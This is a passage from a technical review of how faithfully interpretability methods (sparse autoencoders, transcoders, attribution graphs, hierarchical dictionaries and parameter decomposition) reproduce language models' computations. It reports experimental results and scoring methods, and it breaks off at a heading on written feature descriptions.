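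Gao and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 and found that the rise in loss followed a clean power law in the reconstruction error when they changed only the dictionary size, keeping the number of active latents fixed. Larger dictionaries therefore better preserved both the model's activations and its predictions. At equal reconstruction error, however, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than older designs did.

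### Why a small error can be costly

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, but later layers may depend on those directions to different degrees. Suppose the choice between "Mary" and "John" depends on a single direction that accounts for 1% of the variance. An SAE that omits this direction and reconstructs everything else perfectly has an FVU of only 0.01, but the probability of "Mary" might drop from 0.98 to 0.49, which raises the loss on that word by 0.69 nats. Another SAE could omit a direction with 10% of the variance without affecting the loss, because no later layer uses that direction.

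Braun, Taylor and colleagues warn in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that SAEs may learn more about the structure of the dataset than about the network's computation. They instead train the SAE directly on the substitution test, minimising the KL divergence that its reconstruction causes in the model's output. These end-to-end SAEs tend to have a large reconstruction error and a small KL divergence, so either measure can be low while the other is high. However, even when KL divergence is low, later layers may be reaching the same output through a different computation. One variant therefore also penalises errors in the activations of later layers.

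### Loss as equivalent training compute

A rise in loss of 0.1 nats is hard to judge on its own, so Gao and colleagues convert the loss into the training compute a language model would need to reach it. GPT-4 with their largest SAE in place has the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

This figure is compatible with the 98.2% of loss that the same SAE recovered against zero ablation, because language models improve slowly with compute. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−0.05), where C is compute, and is 1.0 nat for the full model. For a model trained with a tenth of the compute, it would be 10^0.05, or about 1.12 nats. An SAE that adds 0.12 nats to the loss therefore has the same effect as cutting the training compute by nine tenths. If zeroing the layer adds 6 nats, the same SAE recovers 1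 − 0.12/6, or 98% of the loss.

The conversion makes the percentage easier to interpret, but it describes only average loss. GPT-4 running on reconstructed activations may not have the same abilities as a smaller model with equal loss, because the reconstruction errors may affect rare skills or common ones. The test also covered only one layer, five sixths of the way through the network, and texts of 64 tokens. An explanation of the whole model would have to replace many layers, with some loss at each.

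### Errors that looked unusually harmful

A 2024 experiment on GPT-2 suggested that SAE errors affect the model's predictions much more than their size implies. For each activation, the experimenter picked a random point at the same distance from the activation as the SAE's reconstruction. Across the layers, substituting the reconstruction changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as substituting the random point, measured by KL divergence over two million tokens.

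One possible cause was shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs to produce vectors that are too short. As a control, the experimenter rescaled the original activation to the reconstruction's length without changing its direction, which had almost no effect on the model's predictions. Stretching the reconstruction to the correct length did not help either. The harm came from the direction of the error, which seemed to imply that SAEs were making systematic mistakes in the parts of the activation that mattered most to the model's predictions.

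A later correction attributed most of the difference to the random baseline. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, while a random error spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions. If the model responds to only 200 of those dimensions, they contain about 26% of a random error's squared length. An SAE error of the same length lying entirely within those 200 dimensions would increase KL divergence nearly four times as much, assuming KL divergence is proportional to the squared length of the error the model responds to.

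Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a fairer baseline. They drew two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations and used the difference between them as the direction of the error. The SAE errors no longer looked abnormal against this baseline. At layer 6, the SAE errors and the baseline errors had nearly the same effect, although the match varied considerably from layer to layer.

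The correction removes the evidence that SAE errors are peculiar. But these errors still degrade the model's performance several times as much as uniformly random errors of the same size, because they fall where the activations carry information.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear part of the error, which hardly shrinks as dictionaries grow, affects the model's predictions. They added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more from the linear part. At a million latents, the nonlinear part is 12.2 of the 21.9 percentage points of unexplained variance, so by this rule it would cause about half of the rise in loss. The error floor therefore affects the model's behaviour.

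### Replacing every layer at once

To follow a computation from the prompt to the answer, an analyst needs parts they can interpret in every layer. SAEs are hard to use for this because they describe a layer's activations but not how the model computes the next layer's activations from them. A transcoder takes the input to a layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons, and learns to predict the MLP's output using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The trained transcoder can then replace the MLP.

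Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a cross-layer version at Anthropic. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ),  ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{j≤ℓ} W_dec^{j→ℓ} a^j

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises the squared prediction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The researchers estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

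Replacing every MLP's output with the transcoder's gives a replacement model, in which attention still runs as normal. This is a much harder test than replacing the output of one layer. An error in layer 3 changes the input to layer 4, so layer 4's features are computed from activations unlike any in the training data, and the errors from both layers carry into layer 5.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with between 300,000 and 10 million features on an 18-layer research model. The largest left about 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained, with 88 active features per token. The full replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. Agreement rose with the number of features and was higher than for transcoders trained separately on each layer. If each of the 17 replaced layers independently preserved the top token 96% of the time, all of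 them together would preserve it 50% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, but the calculation shows how small errors at each layer can add up to a different top token on half the prompts.

The 50% figure also depends on the prompts. The researchers kept only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easy words that any reasonable substitute would get right. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on a narrow set of task prompts. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) finds that accuracy stays close to the original when transcoders replace only late layers, but drops when they replace every layer at every position. For language models on general text, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November,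 still gives about 50% for full replacement.

### What error nodes do

The replacement model agrees with the original on half the prompts, which is too few for studying a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its normalisation factors and the transcoder's error at each layer and token, e^ℓ = y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ, where y^ℓ is the true MLP output and ŷ^ℓ is the transcoder's estimate of it. They then hold these fixed and add the errors back, so that every activation and output matches the original exactly.

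The match holds for any ŷ^ℓ, because ŷ^ℓ + (y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ) = y^ℓ. Even a transcoder that always output zero would match, because the error term would supply the whole MLP output. Exact agreement on the prompt is therefore no evidence that the features explain anything. The relevant measure is the share of the result that passes through features rather than error terms.

An attribution graph shows this for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the embeddings of the prompt's tokens (the vectors that enter the first layer), the error terms and the candidate output tokens. An edge from s to t has weight a_s × w_st, the activation of s times its linear effect on t. With attention and normalisation fixed, the weights of the edges into a feature add up to the input it receives. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph shows paths from each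 word to features for its first letter, and from those to features that promote "DAG".

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so their causes can't be traced. When the model refused a harmful request with deliberately garbled spelling, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. In a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from five organisations found that error nodes in other models were also often too common for anyone to trace the important circuits.

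### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of an attribution graph runs through features. To compute them, one takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the resulting matrix A, the entry A_ts is the share of node t's input that comes directly from node s. The matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

adds up the influence of one node on another over paths of every length. Let b_s be the influence of node s on the output, averaged over the candidate output tokens by their probability. Then

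replacement score = Σ b_s, summed over the token embeddings

completeness score = Σ w_t (1 − r_t) / Σ w_t, summed over all nodes with inputs

where r_t is the share of t's input that comes directly from error nodes. The weight w_t is b_t for a feature and the token's probability for an output node.

Every path traced back from the output ends at a token embedding or an error node, because only these have no inputs. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. The completeness score also counts the explained steps on paths that end at an error. Suppose the prompt leads to the output through a chain of seven features, and each feature and the output gets 10% of its input from an error. The completeness score is 0.90, but the replacement score is 0.9^8, or 0.43.

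Shorter paths therefore raise the replacement score even if each step is no more accurate. On one representative prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while per-layer transcoders with the same number of features scored 0.37 and 0.78. On another prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the measured replacement scores. The match may be partly coincidence because the scores and path lengths come from different prompts, but path length plausibly explains most of the cross-layer transcoder's higher replacement score.

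But a shorter path may misrepresent the model. For an analogy about Copenhagen and Denmark, the per-layer graph contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. The per-layer graph also had Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the real model does this too, the cross-layer graph omits part of the mechanism even though it scores higher.

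High scores also don't mean that attention has been explained. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced its answer, "B", to the letter B in the prompt, but didn't show how the model identified B as the correct option, because that happened in the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

### What a larger graph or transcoder gains

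Even a sparse transcoder produces graphs too big to read, so researchers prune the least influential nodes and count them as errors. Ameisen and colleagues list four versions of a graph for another acronym.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

The missing share falls from 0.42 to 0.13, roughly halving each time the number of nodes quadruples. The improvement can't continue past the score of the unpruned graph.

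Only a better transcoder can raise that limit. Both scores improved as Ameisen and colleagues added features, with large but diminishing returns. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders helped more than any increase in size.

The researchers also tested whether the error-corrected replacement model works like the original by perturbing an activation in both models and comparing the effects downstream. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy grew considerably over further layers. Adding features to the transcoders improved the match on ordinary prompts and the graph scores, but it did not improve predictions of how the model responds to a perturbation. With larger transcoders, the direction of the response seemed to get slightly worse, and its magnitude was further off. The researchers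 suspect that the fixed normalisation factors cause the errors in magnitude.

The attribution graphs do have some predictive power. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of ablating the first. These ablations covered short ranges of layers, where the replacement model is most reliable.

Changes in training can also improve one measure without improving the others. The joint report describes fine-tuning a set of GPT-2 transcoders on the predictions of the full replacement model. KL divergence improved from 0.33 to 0.20, while the FVU stayed at about 0.23 and the replacement score worsened from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding a direct linear connection from each transcoder's input to its output lowered the reconstruction error but generally did not reduce the dependence on error nodes. The linear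 connection also passes on errors from earlier layers, which do not count toward the replacement score.

### Improvements in 2026

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved the scores by distributing the same number of active features unevenly across layers. When each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B had 10 active features, the FVU was 5 to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. The new method pools the features of all layers and keeps the 360 with the largest effect for each token. Most of the middle layers then get 12 to 14 features, and the last layer gets fewer than one on average.

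The average FVU fell only from 27.6% to 27.1%, and the hardest layers improved by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The replacement score reached 0.617 and completeness 0.902, compared with 0.577 and 0.894 for an alternative design with the same budget. The method therefore improves these measures without using more active features, but it leaves nearly two fifths of the variance in the middle layers unexplained.

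Some of that variance may not matter much. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, built a replacement model from a network's own neurons by keeping only the 50 or so most active ones in each layer. On its own, this model had an FVU above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average. Training one linear map per layer to correct the output brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders, although the FVU remained much higher than theirs. Adding more terms to the correction reduced the FVU further but left the KL divergence unchanged.

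Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons over transcoders trained only for reconstruction, because the linear map was trained partly on KL divergence itself. But other evidence supports their conclusion. In late layers, even without the linear map, the pruned neurons matched the original MLP's response to small changes in its input at least as well as the full transcoder did.

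Their results also suggest that most of the features in a very large transcoder depend on the training run. They trained transcoders of increasing size on one layer of Gemma 3, training each size twice from different random starting points, and counted the features that appeared in both runs. With 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred, and with a million, 22,000 did. The larger transcoder was about 32 times the size but had only a little over twice as many reproducible features, and just under half of these closely matched single neurons.

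Neurons do worse on very specific concepts, such as particular two-word phrases. Graphs built from neurons also have lower replacement scores than graphs built from some transcoders with the same number of active units. Keeping every neuron leaves no error, so the replacement score is exactly 1, but the graph is then as hard to read as the network itself. The score is therefore informative only alongside the number of active units.

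### When the wording changes

All these measurements use ordinary text, but an auditor might rely on a feature labelled "pathogen" to catch dangerous requests however a user phrases them. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested SAEs and transcoders for five families of open models on reworded sentences, from minor changes to full paraphrases. They used the Jaccard index, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, to compare the 20 most active features before and after rewording.

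For minor changes, the index averaged over layers ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and method, so roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features stayed the same. For full paraphrases it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, or about 5 to 14 features. GPT-2's SAEs were the least stable in both cases, and the paper's most dramatic figure, a 95% loss of overlap, comes from their worst layer. The true worst-case overlap may be lower than these figures, since a search over rewordings can miss the most damaging one.

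Stability alone would be a poor target, because a useless SAE whose features never changed would score a perfect 1. Ladner and Althoff therefore also bound the reconstruction error for a whole region of activations around a sentence, built to contain those of its reworded versions. They look for the smallest δ such that

max_i |h_i − SAE(h)_i| ≤ δ for every activation vector h in the region.

Verification software proves an upper bound on this δ, and deliberate attacks give a lower bound. The upper bound holds for every point in the region, unlike an average over test sentences. For GPT-2's layer-1 SAE, the certified δ was below 1, about as large as the changes that rewording causes in the model's own activations. Both bounds rose in later layers, so the increase wasn't just a result of loose proofs.

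They then retrained an SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 with a penalty on the size of its possible errors across the region. The average number of active features fell by 81%, to 13.9, and the certified upper bound on the error fell by about 90%, the largest gain in worst-case fidelity among the methods here. The guarantee still covers one layer at a time, because the certified regions are too small to link into a proof for the whole model. The bound also applies to the error in each coordinate of the activation, and a small error in a coordinate can still change a prediction.

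The features themselves remained unstable after retraining, and only 2 or 3 of the top 20 provably survived a rewording. This instability may come from the model. GPT-2 changes its next-token prediction on 21% of the minor rewordings, and a faithful explanation should change when the computation does. Ladner and Althoff accept this argument and attribute the remaining instability to the model.

The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't account for all of the instability. If every changed prediction came with 20 entirely new features and every unchanged prediction kept all of its features, the average overlap would be 0.79. GPT-2's original SAEs averaged only 0.37 on minor rewordings. Many features must therefore have changed while the top prediction stayed the same, unless the search for bad cases selected changed predictions far more often than they occur overall. Some of these feature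 changes may also be legitimate, since a different word can lead the model to compute the same answer in a different way. To tell which changes are legitimate, researchers would need to compare the change in features with the change in the model's internal computation, and the next-token prediction is too coarse to measure the latter.

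## From coarse features to fine ones

A larger SAE usually has a lower reconstruction error, but its features may differ a lot from those of a smaller one. An analyst who has labelled 16,000 features might then train an SAE with a million. If the new features divide the old ones into finer cases, the old labels stay useful and the extra effort adds detail. But if the new features replace the old ones, the analyst has two competing explanations of the same activations and must redo most of the labelling.

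### What a hierarchy needs

For a fine explanation to refine a coarse one, each coarse part should divide into finer parts that together cover the same cases. The coarse explanation should also stay approximately right after the division, just as "this is a dog" stays true when we learn that the dog is a corgi. Each new level should make the explanation more faithful to the network, since otherwise it only adds length.

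Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, work out when a simple algorithm is a legitimate simplification of a detailed one. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from the others. In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm corresponds to its own group of network variables, and a function converts the group's values into a value of the algorithm's variable. The simplification loses detail, but it is exact if

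τ(state of the network after intervention i) = state of the algorithm after intervention ω(i),

where τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's and ω does the same for interventions. In other words, an analyst who changes something in the network and then simplifies gets the same result as one who simplifies first and makes the corresponding change in the algorithm.

A simple algorithm for the sentence about Mary and John might store the name that appears twice in a single internal variable, R, and output the other name. When John hands over the drink, R is "John" and the output is "Mary". Suppose an analyst thinks that a certain group of attention heads stores R. To test this with an interchange intervention, the analyst also runs the network on a version in which Mary hands over the drink, copies those heads' activations from that run into the original one, and lets the network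 finish. Changing R to "Mary" makes the algorithm output "John", so the network should do the same if those heads store R.

Real networks rarely match a simple algorithm every time, so Geiger and colleagues also define approximate abstraction, which makes faithfulness a matter of degree. One measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the algorithm correctly predicts the network's output. This is stricter than comparing outputs on ordinary inputs, but the score depends on which swaps the analyst tries. For example, swapping activations between two sentences that both repeat "John" would test very little.

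If a coarse algorithm is an exact simplification of a finer one, and the finer one is an exact simplification of the network, then the coarse algorithm is an exact simplification of the network too. When the simplifications are approximate, their errors can add up. If the coarse algorithm disagrees with the finer one on 10% of swaps, and the finer one disagrees with the network on another 10%, the coarse algorithm could disagree with the network on as many as 20%. An analyst therefore has to test every level against the network.

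Ordinary SAE training doesn't include such a test. Researchers train each dictionary size separately, and nothing in the loss connects a large dictionary to a small one.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide a feature into several and lose the original, which is called feature splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) describes a case from earlier work in which a small SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger SAE had three features instead, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters within base64 text. The three are a sensible division of the old feature, but an analyst who sees only the larger dictionary has to work out that they belong together.

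Feature absorption is harder to notice. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent activated on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer activated on "Lily", because a new latent covered that name. An analyst who kept the label "female words" would be wrong about "Lily" and might conclude that the model doesn't represent it as a female name.

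Absorption happens because it lets an SAE describe an activation with fewer active latents. Suppose the activation for "Lily" is the sum of a "female" direction and a direction for the name itself. If each direction has its own latent, both must be active. If the "Lily" latent instead stores the sum of the two directions, the SAE gets the same reconstruction from one latent, and a TopK SAE can activate another latent to represent something else. A larger dictionary may therefore reduce reconstruction error partly by degrading the coarse features.

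### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested how much of a larger dictionary is new. They trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents each, on one layer of GPT-2, then added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If adding a latent lowers the error, it carries information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the added latent duplicates it. As a shortcut, they classed a latent as new if its cosine similarity with every latent direction in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7.

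Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 879 resembled latents in the smallest SAE, and the other 657 had no close match among its 768 latents. One of these new latents activates on the phrase "make sure". On text where it is active, the smaller SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger SAE's is only 0.29 higher.

Differences between training runs probably don't explain most of the new latents, because SAEs of the same size matched on 94% of their latents. This may not hold for very large dictionaries, because few features recurred when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained large transcoders twice.

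Adding all 657 new latents reduced the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%. The full change from 768 to 1,536 latents reduced it by 18%, from 2.72 to 2.22, so the new latents account for about half the improvement. The rest must come from swapping old latents for their counterparts in the larger SAE. Leask and colleagues report that swaps lower the error on average, but also that they generally raise it while reducing the number of active latents. Both could be true if a few swaps lower the error a lot and most raise it slightly.

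Some of the latents that were not new each resembled several old ones, which doesn't fit the idea of splitting. For example, a small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, so it would need two active latents to describe a blue square. A larger SAE with nine latents, one for each combination, would need only one. This makes the description shorter, but "blue square" combines two coarse features and is not a finer version of either.

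Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of a large one. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and described each of the 49,152 directions with about four of them. It split the direction for Einstein into scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model given the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 entries, so many fine features look like combinations of coarse ones.

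The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The other 45% could be detail that exists only at the finer level or error in the meta-SAE. Either way, the two experiments are evidence against the idea that a large enough SAE will find a single correct list of features, because the small dictionaries were incomplete and many entries in the large one could be broken down further. Leask and colleagues conclude that training larger SAEs is unlikely to find such a list, though they don't rule out that one exists. They advise choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

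Their other tests support that advice. Reconstruction error fell with every doubling of dictionary size, reaching 1.14 at 98,304 latents. But larger dictionaries did not consistently improve how accurately a single latent detected a known concept, and the results depended on the dataset. When the researchers removed the latents for one concept and checked whether other concepts survived, larger dictionaries tended to do worse.

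### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training so that coarse features survive inside a large dictionary. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, keeps its latents in a fixed order, and several prefixes of the list must each reconstruct the activation without help from later latents. In the main experiment, on the two-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, the prefixes contained the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and finally all 65,536. The training loss is the sum of their errors:

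L(x) = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + αL_aux

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and L_aux is a standard extra term that brings inactive latents back into use.

Suppose the "female words" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "Lily" latent comes later. If the general latent stopped activating on "Lily", the full reconstruction might be just as good, but the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents would get worse because it doesn't include the "Lily" latent. Summing the losses therefore discourages absorption between latents in different groups, but two latents in the same group can still absorb each other's cases.

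With 40 active latents per token, nesting raised the unexplained variance from 28% to 30%. To measure absorption, Bussmann and colleagues used features for a word's first letter and counted how often such a feature failed on a word that a more specific latent represented instead. The rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for an ordinary SAE. The ordinary SAE also needed about three latents to capture each first letter, while the Matryoshka SAE needed one. This is a large improvement in the reliability of the coarse features for a loss of two points of explained variance. Training the Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer.

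The coarse levels also have to work as explanations on their own. A prefix is a usable coarse dictionary, though a separately trained SAE of the same size is better. Bussmann and colleagues trained another Matryoshka SAE, with prefixes from 2,304 to 36,864 latents, and five separate SAEs with the same sizes and sparsity. The separate SAEs explained more of the variance. They also damaged the language model's predictions less, though this advantage shrank as the prefixes got longer.

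An analyst can choose how much fidelity to give up to reduce absorption. When Bussmann and colleagues gave the longer prefixes more weight in the loss, the model's predictions were about as good as with an ordinary SAE, but absorption increased. Using ten prefixes instead of five reduced absorption slightly but made the predictions considerably worse.

Nesting also changed the effect of using a larger dictionary. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all the tests, including several that training did not optimise for, while other designs often got worse. But on models that play chess and Othello, Matryoshka SAEs did at best about as well as other SAEs.

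Even so, a nested dictionary orders its latents but doesn't record which later ones refine which earlier ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (December 2025) adds that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Features with parents

Other designs build the tree into the SAE. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) builds on evidence that language models represent "corgi" as the sum of a "dog" vector and a vector for what distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. In its design, each top-level latent has its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent is active and adds at most one finer latent. One top-level latent covers marriage, with finer latents for engagement, divorce and marriage itself.

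On Gemma 2, this design had lower reconstruction error and less absorption than ordinary SAEs. Some of the lower error may come from longer descriptions, because up to 32 children can be active alongside the 32 active parents. The top-level features did seem more general. When Muchane and colleagues compared the eight strongest features for English sentences and their French translations, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 differed, compared with 9.8 for an ordinary SAE. *Digging Deeper* (2026) describes a similar design in which each parent can have several active children.

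Making child latents depend on their parents doesn't ensure that the two are related in meaning. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found a latent for times, such as "weekdays" and "morning", that was also weakly active whenever another latent responded to "Republican" or "Democrat". The usual criterion requires only that the parent be active whenever the child is, so the political latent counted as a perfect child of the time latent.

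They therefore add a condition about directions. To find the direction c of the child's concept, they train a linear classifier to recognise the tokens on which the child activates. The pair's score is then

min(c · d_child, c · d_parent),

where the d's are the directions the two latents add to the reconstruction. The score is high only if both latents help to build the child's concept. The latent for times fails this test as a parent of the political one because its direction has little to do with politics.

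The Tree SAE enforces the dependence on parents and encourages the shared direction by requiring each level, together with those above it, to reconstruct the activation. On GPT-2, it reconstructed activations better than a Matryoshka SAE and had about the same absorption. It also contained many more pairs that met both conditions, but this comparison favours it because it was designed to meet them. However, it has more latents that never activate than other SAEs do, and some of its parent–child pairs still fail the test.

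### Taking the weights apart

All of these SAEs describe activations, and the analyst still chooses how many parts to divide them into. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights, in the hope that the network's own structure will determine how many parts there are.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an attribution-based version. It looks for components P_c that add up to the network's weights θ:

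Σ_c P_c = θ

On any given input, only a few components should matter, and removing the rest should not change the output. The method requires this to hold for any combination of the unneeded components, whether the analyst removes them completely or partly. Otherwise, components unrelated to how the network works could pass the test because their errors cancel when the analyst removes them all at once.

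The attribution-based method required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for all but very small networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with a method that needs less computation. The newer method divides each weight matrix into rank-one pieces that each read one direction and write one direction, and trains a function to predict which pieces matter on each input (*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, 2025).

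In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) then decomposed a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 and lets its strength take any value from g to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 must stay fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. At each stage of training, a search picks strengths that damage the output as much as possible, and training adjusts the pieces and importances to limit the damage.

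This penalizes splitting. Suppose the method replaced one mechanism with ten near-copies for ten contexts and marked only one as important at a time. The search could turn the other nine back on, making the combined output far too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, in transcoders trained on the same model, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

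The equal number of pieces across runs suggests that the method isn't just dividing the network as finely as it can, though the runs may not have found the same pieces. The error also stayed about the same in all four runs, so extra capacity didn't improve fidelity. The table shows how well the main decomposition reproduces the model. The last column gives the fraction of its original training the model had completed when it had the same loss as the decomposition.

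| Pieces in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An explanation that uses only the pieces marked as important therefore performs like a model about an eighth of the way through training. Under a longer search for damaging strengths, the decomposition fails altogether, with the KL divergence from the original model rising from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, but with divergences this high, the claim that unneeded pieces can be removed in any combination holds only for weak attacks. Unlike an SAE, whose error keeps falling but whose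 units change as its dictionary grows, this method has a stable number of units and an error that does not fall.

So far, scaling up has meant giving up part of the approach. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone can't determine which decomposition reflects what the model does. They tie each piece to a feature of the activations and train the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix, which is much easier in a deep model than tracing effects to the final prediction.

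They tested this on single matrices in models with up to eight billion parameters. For Gemma 2, a language model judge was shown four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and it picked the odd one out 62% of the time. For pieces from Bushnaq and colleagues' method, it did so 20% of the time, which is no better than chance. But the new method drops the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, because enforcing it gave mixed or harmful results. That requirement was the reason to expect a stable number of pieces, so dropping it may bring splitting back.

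### Refinement with a guarantee

For a different kind of explanation, researchers can prove that each refinement is valid. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) explains a single prediction with a sufficient set of input features, such as pixels. If those features keep their values, the network gives the same answer however the others vary within a given range.

In one small example, a network with three inputs chooses between two classes. When the second and third inputs are fixed and the first varies between 0 and 1, the score for class 1 stays between 15 and 22 and the score for class 2 stays between 46 and 55. The network always chooses class 2, so the second and third inputs are a sufficient explanation.

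Proving that an explanation is valid is slow for a large network, so Bassan and colleagues merge neurons that behave alike to make a much smaller one. The smaller network outputs a range for each class that contains the original network's score. If one class's range lies above all the others, the original network must also predict that class, and the explanation is valid for both networks. However, merging widens the ranges, so a coarse explanation may include more pixels than the original network requires.

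The method then restores some of the merged neurons, which narrows the ranges, and tries to remove more pixels. Each new explanation is a subset of the previous one. The process ends when no pixel can be removed from the set, although a different set might be smaller.

This comes close to a true hierarchy, since every coarse explanation remains correct and each step makes it more specific. But the explanations get shorter, not more faithful. Each is already sufficient at the coarsest level, and more computation only removes unnecessary pixels.

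The guarantee doesn't carry over to learned features because it relies on two properties that SAEs lack. One is that the ranges always contain the original network's output. An SAE gives a single reconstruction, with no limit on how far it may be from the true activation on a new input. The certified error bounds that Ladner and Althoff computed for SAEs would limit this error, but only for one layer at a time and for small regions around a sentence.

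The other property is that every level uses the same pixels, so one explanation can be a subset of another. In *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing*, Murdoch (2019) relied on the same property to arrange the words of a sentence into a tree of larger and larger groups, each with a score for its contribution to the prediction. But a larger SAE has a new set of features. Even if both dictionaries had proven error bounds, an analyst could not obtain the finer explanation by removing entries from the coarser one, and a proof about the old "female words" latent would not apply to the new one that skips "Lily".

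## Written descriptions of features and neurons

An SAE doesn't come with labels like "female words", so someone has to read the texts that activate each latent and write down what those texts have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for a million latents, so researchers now leave most of the work to language models. An analyst who wants better descriptions can show the model more examples, allow longer descriptions, test and revise them, or use a stronger model.

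### How a model writes and scores a description

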